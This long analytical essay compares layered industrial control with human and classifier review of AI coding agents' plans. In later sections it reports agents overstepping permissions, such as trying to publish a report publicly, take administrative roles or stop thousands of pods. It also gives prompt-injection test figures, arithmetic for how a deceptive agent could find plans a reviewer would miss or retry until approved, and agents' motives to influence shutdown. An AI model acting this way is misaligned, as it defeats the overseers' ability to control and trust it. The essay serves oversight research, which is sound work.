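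She should therefore accept a segment only if she would be content for it to be the last. The first row fails this test and encryption passes. Moving the orders and deleting the copies in one longer segment also passes and is worth 2, but she has to wait longer for her next look. A first segment also passes if its approved backup deletes the copies when no further approval arrives and the agent can't skip that backup.

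The test is strict. If she knew that the second segment would follow with probability p, the first row would be worth 3p − 1 on average, which beats encryption when p is above two thirds. She rarely knows p, which depends partly on the agent whose plan she is judging. Some work also has no useful halfway point. Half a bridge fails the test however little it costs, so whoever funds a bridge has to judge the whole project before the first segment, then continue unless there is a reason to stop.

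## How can a slow reviewer govern a fast executor?

A slow reviewer can govern a fast executor by setting its targets and limits, provided that the executor corrects its own errors between reviews and an automatic check enforces the limits at every action. Engineers have long arranged machines in layers this way, with each layer deciding less often than the one below it. A layer that sets goals and limits for a faster one is called a supervisory layer, and it can be human or automatic.

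### Layers in a plant and a power grid

In a chemical plant, a local regulator adjusts a valve every second or so to hold a flow or a temperature at its set value. Every minute or so, a receding-horizon controller chooses new set values for many regulators at once. Every few hours, an optimizer calculates which operating point earns the most at current prices.

Power grids control their frequency in three layers. When a power station fails, the frequency starts to fall. Primary control, in the generators, raises their output within seconds and stops the fall, but leaves the frequency below its target. Secondary control, run from a control centre, returns the frequency to 50 or 60 hertz over several minutes. In tertiary control, operators bring in other power stations so that the generators that responded first have spare capacity again.

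| Layer in the plant | Passes down | Passes up |
|---|---|---|
| Economic optimizer | The best operating point | |
| Receding-horizon controller | Set values for the regulators | Whether the plant can reach the operating point, and which limit prevents it |
| Local regulator | The valve opening | The measured flow, and whether the valve is already fully open |

Without the report about the valve, the controller would keep commanding more flow than the valve can supply. The layers also need a rule for which one decides what. In *A switched MPC approach to hierarchical control*, by Scattolini, Colaneri and De Vito, a slow upper layer chooses which actuators to use until its next decision and what they must deliver, while a lower layer controls the chosen actuators. *On the design of hierarchical control systems with MPC* (Picasso, Romani and Scattolini, 2009) treats three layers with different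 time scales and discusses the communication protocol that coordinates them.

The upper layers mostly pass down targets because a target stays useful longer than an action. If the fuel quality drops an hour after the last decision, a furnace with a fixed valve opening cools down, whereas a regulator with a temperature target opens the valve further.

### Letting the fast layer settle

The fast layer has to finish responding to one decision before the slow layer judges the result and makes the next. If a regulator halves its remaining error at each tick, 25 percent of the error is left after 2 ticks and 0.1 percent after 10.

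Suppose a controller has to raise the temperature by 10 degrees. At each decision it measures the shortfall and adds that amount to the regulator's set value.

| Decision | Rise so far, with 2 ticks between decisions | Rise so far, with 10 ticks between decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 9.99 |
| 3 | 11.25 | 10.01 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 10.31 | 10.00 |

At the second decision in the middle column, the regulator was still moving toward the set value. The controller responded to the remaining 2.5-degree gap as if the set value were too low, raised it to 12.5, and overshot. A controller that predicts the rest of the regulator's response can decide sooner, but it then depends on an accurate model of the layer below.

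A manager can make the same mistake by checking an agent's change halfway through, finding six tests failing, and ordering a repair that the agent was about to make.

### A guarantee for two layers

Rosolia and Ames (2020), in *Multi-Rate Control Design Leveraging Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control Policies*, prove when a slow planner and a fast tracker together never break a constraint. The planner uses a simplified model of the system, and the tracker uses the full one. Four conditions are sufficient:

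1. From any safe state, and under any permitted command from the planner, the tracker keeps the system within its limits until the next plan.
2. Over the same interval, the tracker keeps the real state within a fixed error band around the planned state.
3. At every planning time, wherever in the band the system is, its state is safe and the planner has a permitted command.
4. Each new plan starts within the error band of the real state.

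The proof repeats one argument at every planning time. Conditions 1 and 2 keep the system safe until the next planning time and leave it inside the band. Condition 3 then supplies a safe state and a permitted command, and condition 4 puts the new plan close to the real state again.

Their design meets these conditions under several assumptions. The planning model is linear, and the real system's behaviour varies smoothly with its state. The tracker can always find an action that respects both the limits and the error band, whatever permitted command the planner sends. The planner's terminal safe set must remain valid even with the worst tracking error at every step, and an admissible plan must exist at the start. The assumption about the tracker is probably the hardest to check, because the set of states in which it holds can be difficult to compute. The proof also assumes that the tracker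 adjusts its action continuously, whereas a computer can only do so at intervals. In the simulations, the tracker updated its action 1,000 times a second.

Rosolia and Ames simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle whose upright rod falls over without constant correction. The rod's angle could not exceed 0.78 radians, about 45 degrees. The tracker had to keep the angle within 0.05 radians of the plan, so the planner had to limit the planned angle to about 0.73 radians one step ahead. The margin grows for later steps because errors accumulate, as in tube control.

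In a test without limits on the state, a planner that ran twice a second with N = 10 steered the Segway about as well as a single nonlinear controller that replanned 100 times a second with N = 500. In a test that limited the rod's angle, with the planner running ten times a second, the two layers together kept the rod within the limit. Controllers with the same kind of margin but no fast tracker exceeded it, because nothing kept their errors small enough for the margin to cover. However, each plan took about 0.1 seconds to compute, which is the whole interval between plans at ten plans a second.

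The size of the margin also depends on what the planner may ask for. Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, derive a bound on the tracking error that an engineer can calculate beforehand:

```
largest tracking error  =  the larger of   the bound from the starting states

γ × the largest command the planner may give
```

The starting states usually matter little, so the error depends on γ, a number set by the tracker's design. With γ = 0.1, a planner that may give commands of up to 2 needs a margin of 0.2, while one limited to 1 needs only 0.1. Smaller commands therefore leave more of the permitted space available. In the researchers' maze simulation, the bound was close to the actual errors, and a faster tracker followed the plan more precisely. The guarantee applies only to linear systems and covers the robot's position only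 at the planner's time steps, so the robot could still cut a corner between steps.

The town council's reserve was this kind of margin, but nobody had calculated how far the contractor's spending could deviate from the plan between reviews, and the reserve ran out by month 6.

### When the upper layer changes the goal

The proof of recursive feasibility assumes that the terminal safe set stays the same from one plan to the next. If a supervisor changes the goal, that set changes too, and the planner may then have no admissible plan.

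Rosolia, Singletary and Ames (2020), in *Unified Multi-Rate Control*, put a slow decision-maker in charge of faster controllers on a Segway-like robot that searches a grid for science samples without knowing which areas it can cross. The decision-maker picks the next cell each time the robot reaches its current goal. A receding-horizon planner plans a path to that cell 20 times a second, and a tracker adjusts the wheels 1,000 times a second in simulation and 800 times a second on the real robot.

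If the planner finds no path to the new cell, it plans towards the old one again, with one step fewer each time. After at most N steps the robot is nearly at rest in the old cell. The researchers assume that the planner can always find a path to the new cell from there, so the new goal is only postponed.

A reviewer can give an agent the same rule. If she decides to use a different database supplier after the agent has moved half the customers, the agent finishes the approved segment or goes back to the segment's start before turning to the new supplier. This is too slow in an emergency, when the agent needs its backup manoeuvre.

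### Robots with a slow planner and a fast policy

Figure, a humanoid robot company, uses neural networks for both the slow and the fast layer. Its *Helix* presents a 2025 system that controls a robot's whole upper body, including individual fingers. A model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. A network with 80 million parameters sends movement commands 200 times a second, or 22 to 29 times for each update from the larger model.

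Figure's later system has three layers. The top layer handles tasks such as "walk to the dishwasher and open it", according to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*. The middle network sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a third network turns them into motor commands 1,000 times a second, according to *Introducing Helix 02*, notes on Figure's own description. eWeek also reports that the third network replaced more than 109,000 lines of code.

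The third network acts five times for each new joint target. If it halved its error with each action, about 3 percent of the error would remain when the next target arrived. We can't tell from the rates alone whether it does, and a learned network has no known error band unless someone proves or measures one.

The top layer also passes down "latents", strings of numbers that the networks learned to use during training. A person can't check a latent against a limit as she can a target temperature, so she has to limit such a robot lower down, for example by capping its joint forces or fencing off the area where it may move.

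### How often people look

With coding agents, the slow layer is usually a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

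Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. A typical session has about four prompts from the user, each of which sets off an average of about 10 actions and sometimes more than 100. People make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it, which resembles the division between a planner and a tracker. Users who know the subject well hand over more at a time, with an expert's prompt setting off about 12 actions and a novice's about 5.

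The agent also writes about 2,400 words per turn. Reading them all at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes, far longer than the median turn. The word count and the turn duration come from different samples, so the comparison is rough, but a person who read everything would clearly be the bottleneck.

Few researchers have measured how long reviews take. The closest figures concern pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median time to merge was shorter for agents' pull requests than for people's in every month it covered. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging, and suggests that agents' changes may be smaller and more focused. Time to merge includes waiting, and a quick merge can mean an easy review or none. In *These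 Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61 percent of agents' pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review. By its counts, about 16 percent had a recorded review from a person, although some maintainers may have looked without commenting.

New users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. The share of turns that users interrupt also rises with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is reasonable, but the data don't show whether the interruptions came in time, and a 45-second turn leaves little time to notice a problem.

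### What only a fast check can do

How much an executor can do before a reviewer stops it depends on every delay in between:

```
actions before a stop  =  actions per second × (time until the next look

+ time to decide

+ time until the stop takes effect)
```

Suppose an agent sends an email every 4 seconds. A person checks every 5 minutes and needs a minute to see that the emails are wrong, and the stop takes effect 4 seconds later. The agent can send 91 wrong emails before it stops. A program that blocks every email after the 20th in an hour limits the damage to 20 emails an hour, whether or not anyone is checking.

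| What goes wrong | What the reviewer can do | What an automatic check can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to write outside its folder | Set the boundary beforehand | Block the write |
| The agent sends too many emails | Choose the limit, and deal with the ones already sent | Stop at the limit |
| The agent works on the wrong problem | Change the goal | Nothing, if every action is within its limits |
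| The agent becomes untrustworthy | Withdraw its permission | Refuse its next action |

Withdrawing permission works only if something checks the permission before each action. A safety filter or a simpler rule can do this, but only for limits written in a form a program can test. For example, a $50 cap on refunds would not stop a hundred $49 refunds to the wrong customers.

Unlike a Segway, most software agents can wait. Of the kinds of safeguard that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies, only runtime approval pauses the agent for a human decision. If an agent takes 10 actions in 45 seconds and a person needs 20 seconds to approve each, the turn takes more than 4 minutes, compared with 65 seconds if the person approves only once. Designers therefore try to ask for approval less often, for example by requesting one decision on an abstract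 plan, or by setting rules that allow some actions, forbid others and require approval for the rest.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) gives a concrete set of such rules for a scientific computing system. By default, the system's agents may read anything relevant and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they must ask before they submit a workflow or write anywhere else in the home directory. The rule on writing protects the files that contain the agent's permissions, which it could otherwise edit to remove its limits. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe a similar compromise. Because each approval request takes time and attention, they let the agent work freely in a closed-off workspace and require approval beyond it.

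The number of requests could fall much further if people decided only on irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of about a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. But Claude made that classification, and a program that classifies actions this way will sometimes be wrong. Fewer requests may also help people take each one seriously, since many developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) often approve some kinds of action without close review.

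### Decisions based on an old state

Delay can turn a sensible correction into a harmful one. Suppose a company has 10 more servers than it needs. Each morning a manager orders a correction based on a report of the previous morning's numbers, and an agent carries it out at once.

| Morning | Surplus now | Surplus in the report | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Remove 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | Remove 10 |
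| 3 | −10 | 0 | None |
| 4 | −10 | −10 | Add 10 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 | Add 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | None |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | Remove 10 |

Each order is correct given the report, but the company swings forever between too many servers and too few. If the report were two days old, the swings would grow, with a surplus of 40 servers on the ninth morning, and the company would do better with no manager.

She can avoid this by accounting for the orders she has given since the report's date. On the second morning she would see that the report doesn't yet include the removal of 10 servers, and order nothing. She can also make smaller corrections. If she removes only a quarter of the reported surplus each time, the actual surplus falls from 10 to 7.5, 5, 3.1 and 1.9, more slowly but without swinging.

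Even a short delay between plans can have a measurable effect on a machine. Rosolia and colleagues found that, on the simulated Segway that searched for samples, the tracker had little to correct just after each new plan. Its effort then grew until the next plan, 50 milliseconds later, because the planner's simplified model became less accurate as the robot moved away from the state it had planned from.

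A fast layer can compensate for part of the delay if the slow layer gives it a rule to apply to the current state. The manager could tell the agent to keep 10 percent of the servers spare and let it count them itself. Approvals can take the same form. If at nine a reviewer approves deleting a list of 300 inactive accounts and the agent deletes them at noon, it also deletes the accounts of customers who have logged in since the approval. If she approves deleting only those that are still inactive, the agent has to check each account just before deleting it.

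## Which of these guarantees hold when people approve an AI system's plans?

Limits that software enforces at every action, and backups that need no new approval, can protect people from an AI agent's mistakes much as they do from a machine's. The guarantees of steady progress mostly don't carry over, because they require a reliable model and a fixed cost function, and few tasks people give agents have either. Guarantees that depend on a reviewer's judgement are weaker still, because people approved most of the dangerous actions put to them in one large test, and an agent may also conceal some of its aims.

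### When agents ask for approval

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, since agents are rare in other fields, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can ask for a plan and accept or reject it before the agent changes anything.

Once work begins, the agent's next request for approval usually comes when an action would cross a boundary. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex runs by default in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, where it can read files, edit the project folder and run commands, but can't use the network. It has to ask before it leaves the sandbox. Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which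 people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a second model as the reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts actions into safe and risky ones and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. In OpenAI's version, a separate agent judges each request to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions. The agent carries out 9,280 inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. After four of the denials the agent finds a safer way, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

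Some agents work unattended. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer's jobs that compile daily notes on their own. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring for the agents its own staff use. According to *Running Codex safely*, when an alert reports unusual behaviour, a second AI system inspects the agent's logs, and its analysis goes to the security team.

In all these arrangements, the agent's attempt at a certain kind of action triggers a request, rather than a set amount of work, so the commitment length m has no upper limit inside the sandbox. Safety there depends on the constraint and hardly at all on how often people review the agent's work.

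### Proposals built on bounded plans

Eric Drexler proposes replacing the single agent that plans and acts with an "open agency", in which some models generate a variety of plans, others criticize and compare them, people choose one, and task-oriented agents carry it out in increments. Independent monitoring then guides revisions. Every task has a time limit and a budget, but Drexler sets no interval after which an approval expires. He thinks the model suits work such as building a factory, where the parts take time and many skills, but not driving a car, where decisions come too fast.

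In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed that people build a model of the world that they can understand, state what they want in its terms, and let a program search for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Stakeholders review reports on the policy and decide whether to deploy it. The deployed policy gives narrow tasks to agents with very short horizons. Dalrymple's thesis about time limits is that developers can train agents that are capable within a fixed period and have no reason to entrench themselves beyond it. The limit for the top-level policy might be decades, but the architecture also allows a faster cycle, in which people decide every few days whether to redeploy the top-level agent and that agent decides the same for its subordinates.

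Dalrymple now regards that draft as largely outdated. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), his later plan for a British research programme, puts a "gatekeeper" between the agent and the world. An AI system searches for a proof that a policy will probably stay within its safety limits for a finite period, and a simple program checks the proof. If the check fails, a backup policy takes over, which performs worse but is safe in more situations. This is closer to a safety filter with a terminal safe set than anything in the coding products is.

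The programme has since changed direction, moving £18 million from training AI systems to tools for modelling and proof. Its current director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She also points out that as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit.

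### Predicting what an action will do

The argument for recursive feasibility starts from the state the last plan predicted. A refinery's controller can compute that state from equations, but an agent that edits files and calls other companies' services often has only the language model's prediction of it. A step can also fail in ways that the plan doesn't cover.

Anthropic describes one such case among its own staff. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Permission to upload a report to a company drive doesn't cover publishing it, but approval of a plan that consisted only of "share the report" might seem to.

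Prediction also fails in much simpler settings, as when agents in the Coin Collector test reached rooms that their plans hadn't named.

Dalrymple deals with this by choosing applications that scientists already understand, that people can measure in enough detail, and whose outcomes don't depend too sensitively on the starting conditions. Balancing an electricity grid is one of his examples. Negotiating with a supplier would probably not meet these criteria, because nobody can predict the supplier's reply well enough.

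Without a good predictive model, nobody can prove that an admissible plan will exist at the next review. The sandbox still blocks a write outside the project folder, whether or not anyone foresaw the attempt. The executor can also stop at the first result that differs from what the approved plan stated. Stopping doesn't guarantee that there will be a next plan, but it gives reviewers an early warning that there may be none.

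### Measuring the state

A person reviewing an AI agent's plans often learns about the state of the work from the agent's own summary, whereas a thermometer in a chemical plant works independently of the controller.

Developers reduce this dependence by showing the reviewer more than the summary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent sees the exact action that needs approval and a compact transcript, which typically includes the user's messages and relevant tool results, so it still sees only a selection. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that its classifier may allow a risky action if it doesn't know enough about the user's environment.

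One missing fact can change whether an action should be approved. Sending code to a company's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one is a leak. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check whether the destination is public or private. The classifier also checks what unsaved work exists before a command that could discard it. Anthropic attributes most of the improvement in one round of testing to this kind of context.

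A program can enforce some limits with partial information. To enforce "delete only accounts that have been inactive for a year", it needs only one date per account. Judging whether a plan leaves the company able to operate takes much more information, and the judgement fails if the reviewer doesn't know that one service still depends on the old database.

### Bounding the errors

Tube control leaves room for every error up to a stated size, but an agent's errors have no natural size. According to Anthropic, when a user asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another session it tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods, which are small groups of programs on a computing cluster, and to queue deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier stopped both attempts. Each went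 from ordinary work to an action with very large effects in a single step, so an average over earlier steps would have given no warning.

Suppose an agent averages one serious error per 1,000 actions. The chance of at least one serious error is about 10 percent over 100 actions and 63 percent over 1,000. Dividing the work into short segments doesn't change these figures. It only limits how much the agent does between an error and the next review, and a single deletion can do all its harm before that review.

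Engineers can bound what the agent is able to do. If its password only allows it to read billing data, choosing the wrong role can't give it administrative control. An hourly limit on how many processes it can stop would work like the cap on emails in the earlier example. These bounds hold however badly the agent errs, but they cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to limit.

### Knowing a safe state

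For software, people often know a safe state, because version control keeps earlier versions of every file. OpenAI's Codex builds on this by recommending the mode in which the agent edits freely when it starts in a folder under version control, and read-only access otherwise. By default, it also makes the folder that holds the saved versions read-only, so ordinary edits can't damage it. The last saved version serves as a rough terminal safe set, since the user can return to it and stay there as long as necessary.

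It is a safe state only for the files, since restoring them doesn't take back a secret that has reached a public site. Anthropic's classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so the user has to run such a command herself or leave auto mode.

Some work falls between these cases because a safe state exists but nobody has identified it. A company halfway through changing its payroll system can probably pause somewhere, but finding out where takes someone who knows the payroll. Until someone identifies a safe place to pause, a reviewer can check that each segment breaks no limit, but she can't rule out a dead end.

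### Keeping the goal fixed

The proof of progress compares the cost of each new plan with the cost of the old one, using the same cost function for both. An agent has no written cost function, and its working goal may shift during a long task. In the failed upload, the agent kept the goal of sharing the report but lost the unstated condition that the report stay inside the company.

Drexler would keep goals outside the agent and supply them as instructions each time, so that people can change them without a struggle. Reviewers can likewise keep the measure of progress outside the agent. Suppose an agent has to move 40 tables to a new database, and the reviewer's own program counts the tables it hasn't yet verified there. After three segments the count is 22. If the next proposed segment would leave the count at 22, the agent must either give a reason the reviewer accepts or continue with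 the old plan.

This limits the damage from a shifting goal only if the count reflects what the company needs. An agent that scores well by disabling the checking program would pass the same test. If the goal drifts and nobody measures progress separately, the enforced limits still hold, but there is no longer any assurance that the work will finish.

### How well people spot a dangerous action

People may pay less attention to each plan when they have to approve plans more often, whereas a sensor doesn't get worse when a controller reads it more often. Shorter segments can therefore lose some of the protection they are meant to add.

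Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what looked like a coding study. The testers knew they were part of an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6 percent |
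| Classifier | 937 | 89 percent |
| Either of them | 943 | 89.6 percent |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 percent, compared with about 15 percent of those it caught. A person checking commands after the classifier would therefore have added almost nothing. The numbers are small, but the testers and the classifier may tend to miss the same commands, in which case using both protects less than one would expect from their separate scores.

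Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

The study has weaknesses. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

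Data from ordinary use suggest the same. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of individual requests, and most of those requests are probably harmless. Almost half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything. Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

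People treat whole plans differently, rejecting 39 percent of those that Claude presents for approval. This shows that they read plans and have opinions about them, but many of the refusals may be about design or scope rather than danger. The experiment tested only single commands, so it is unknown how often people catch a harmful step in a plausible twenty-step plan.

### An agent that works against the check

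Unlike a disturbance such as wind, an agent might look for the weak point in a controller. How much this matters depends on the kind of guarantee the reviewer relies on.

Some guarantees cover the worst case. Tube control allows for every sequence of errors within the stated size, so even an opponent who chose each error to do the most harm could not break the limit. A working sandbox without network access stops every attempt to send data out, whatever the reason. The BMW that followed a deliberately malicious planner stayed safe because its checking program predicted the traffic itself and didn't rely on the planner's claims.

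Other guarantees hold only on average, and they can become meaningless against an opponent. Suppose 1 plan in 100 is bad and a reviewer misses 1 percent of bad plans. If the bad plans come about by accident, 1 plan in 10,000 is bad and gets approved. But if the agent can privately work out which plans the reviewer would miss, it can consider 100 bad plans, have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that would pass, and submit that one.

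An agent may try to get past a check even if it has no hidden aims. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent's training rewards completing the user's task, so it tends to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Their reviewing agent denied 90.3 percent of the artificial cases in which an overeager agent moved data, weakened security or did something irreversible, but a refused agent can try again. If a check catches 89 percent of attempts, three independent attempts have a 30 percent chance of getting at least one through, and twenty have a 90 percent chance. Real attempts at the same thing resemble one another, so the true chances are probably lower. Even so, OpenAI stops the agent after repeated denials, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

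Outsiders can also turn an agent against its user through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. OpenAI's reviewer denied 99.3 percent of the artificial test cases in three categories of such attacks and 90.2 percent across all categories. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious. Anthropic commissioned a comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times on each model.

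| Agent | Successful attacks with automatic review | Successful attacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0 percent | 0.09 percent on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83 percent | 19.03 percent |

The reviewer stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against OpenAI's model. Almost no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's model even without the reviewer, so the agent's own resistance mattered more than the check. Anthropic paid for the test. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, so the ranking may not last.

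The hardest case is an agent that pursues hidden aims of its own. Trębacz and colleagues state that their reviewer does not protect against this, because a request can look harmless while serving a hidden purpose, and because the agent can act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor. A coding agent's product eventually leaves the sandbox, for example when people install the program it wrote. A flaw that the agent deliberately put in the program would leave the sandbox looking like ordinary work.

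Tests can imitate such an agent only in part. Apollo Research, a British company that studies deceptive AI, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used the results to improve its classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. The classifier also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen, which suggests it hadn't merely learned the examples. But these attacks came from people trying to find gaps, so they can't show what a more capable model would try, or how often current models try anything of the kind.

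Frequent review may give such an agent a motive to secure approval. Suppose an agent cares only about its score, a refusal means a score of zero, and the chance of refusal is 39 percent, the share of plans that Claude Code's users reject. The agent would then gain from spending up to 39 percent of its working time on making approval certain. In practice, a refusal usually leads to a revised plan rather than a zero, which weakens the motive but doesn't remove it. A time limit doesn't remove it either, because the agent would have no reason to keep running after the deadline but would still have a reason to prevent an earlier stop.

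Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing an agent's motive to influence whether it is stopped by training it to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent chooses as if its actions couldn't affect how long it will run. If it spent ten minutes making a refusal less likely, it would lose ten minutes of work whether the reviewer stopped it or let it continue. Since it ignores the change in the odds, it has no reason to spend the time.

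The proof applies to agents that already have these preferences. A developer would still need to train an agent to have them and confirm that the training had worked. The proof also doesn't cover every kind of influence. An agent could be neutral about how long it runs and still describe the plan it prefers too favourably when the alternative is another plan of the same length.

Drexler proposes having several independent systems compare and criticize the plans, so that one dishonest system can't decide the outcome alone. Poorly explained plans would be good candidates for rejection. This review helps only if the critics notice different things and don't cooperate with the planner. Critics built from the same model could share its blind spots, like the testers and the classifier whose misses seemed to overlap. Sceptics also object that a system capable enough to make the important plans already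 poses the whole problem, however many smaller systems surround it. Separating the roles does at least force the planner to put its plan in a form that others can read and reject, which a single agent can avoid.

If the agent does work against the check, the only protections left are those that don't depend on its honesty, such as permissions it can't change, limits that a separate program enforces, and a backup that others can start. The reviewer's approval of a plan adds little unless she or her tools can verify the plan's effects independently.

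### Safeguard or reassurance?

The case that approval cycles mostly reassure is strong when a person approves each command. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites an earlier figure of 93 percent for approvals in Claude Code and the growing share of users who approve everything automatically, though it considers the full picture more nuanced than nobody reviewing anything. A company that records a person's approval for each of 200 commands can document oversight, but if its employees perform like the testers, they would stop about one dangerous command in twenty by the end of the day.

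Supporters can answer that approval not only catches bad actions but also makes the agent state a plan, gives people a chance to change the goal, and delays irreversible steps until someone approves them. Agents also often find a better way after a refusal. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex continued successfully after more than half of the denials. Even companies that promote automatic review still have people review some actions. Anthropic, for example, recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

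The two views are partly about different things. Approving single commands by hand is a weak safeguard, and the decline over a session suggests that more requests would weaken it further. Approving a plan with enforced limits does protect against mistakes, mainly because of the limits. Neither has been shown to stop an agent that conceals what it is doing, and a record of approvals would look the same whether or not the agent was concealing something.

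### What a segment still needs

Six requirements remain useful when an AI agent carries out the plan. The first three don't rely on the agent's honesty, and the last three depend on what people know about the state of the work.

| Requirement on the segment | Assumption it still needs |
|---|---|
| A separate program enforces its limits at every action | The agent can't change or bypass that program, and the limits cover the harm that matters |
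| The worst action within its permissions is tolerable | Someone has worked out what those permissions allow, including in combination with earlier segments |
| An approved backup can start at any point without a new approval | The backup still works, and the agent can't disable it |
| It ends in a state that people would accept if no further segment followed | Someone knows such a state, and it stays safe for as long as the review takes |
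| The facts behind the approval are checked again just before each action that depends on them | The measurement doesn't come from the agent's own account |
| The reviewer's own measure of the remaining work falls | The measure stays the same between reviews and reflects what people want |
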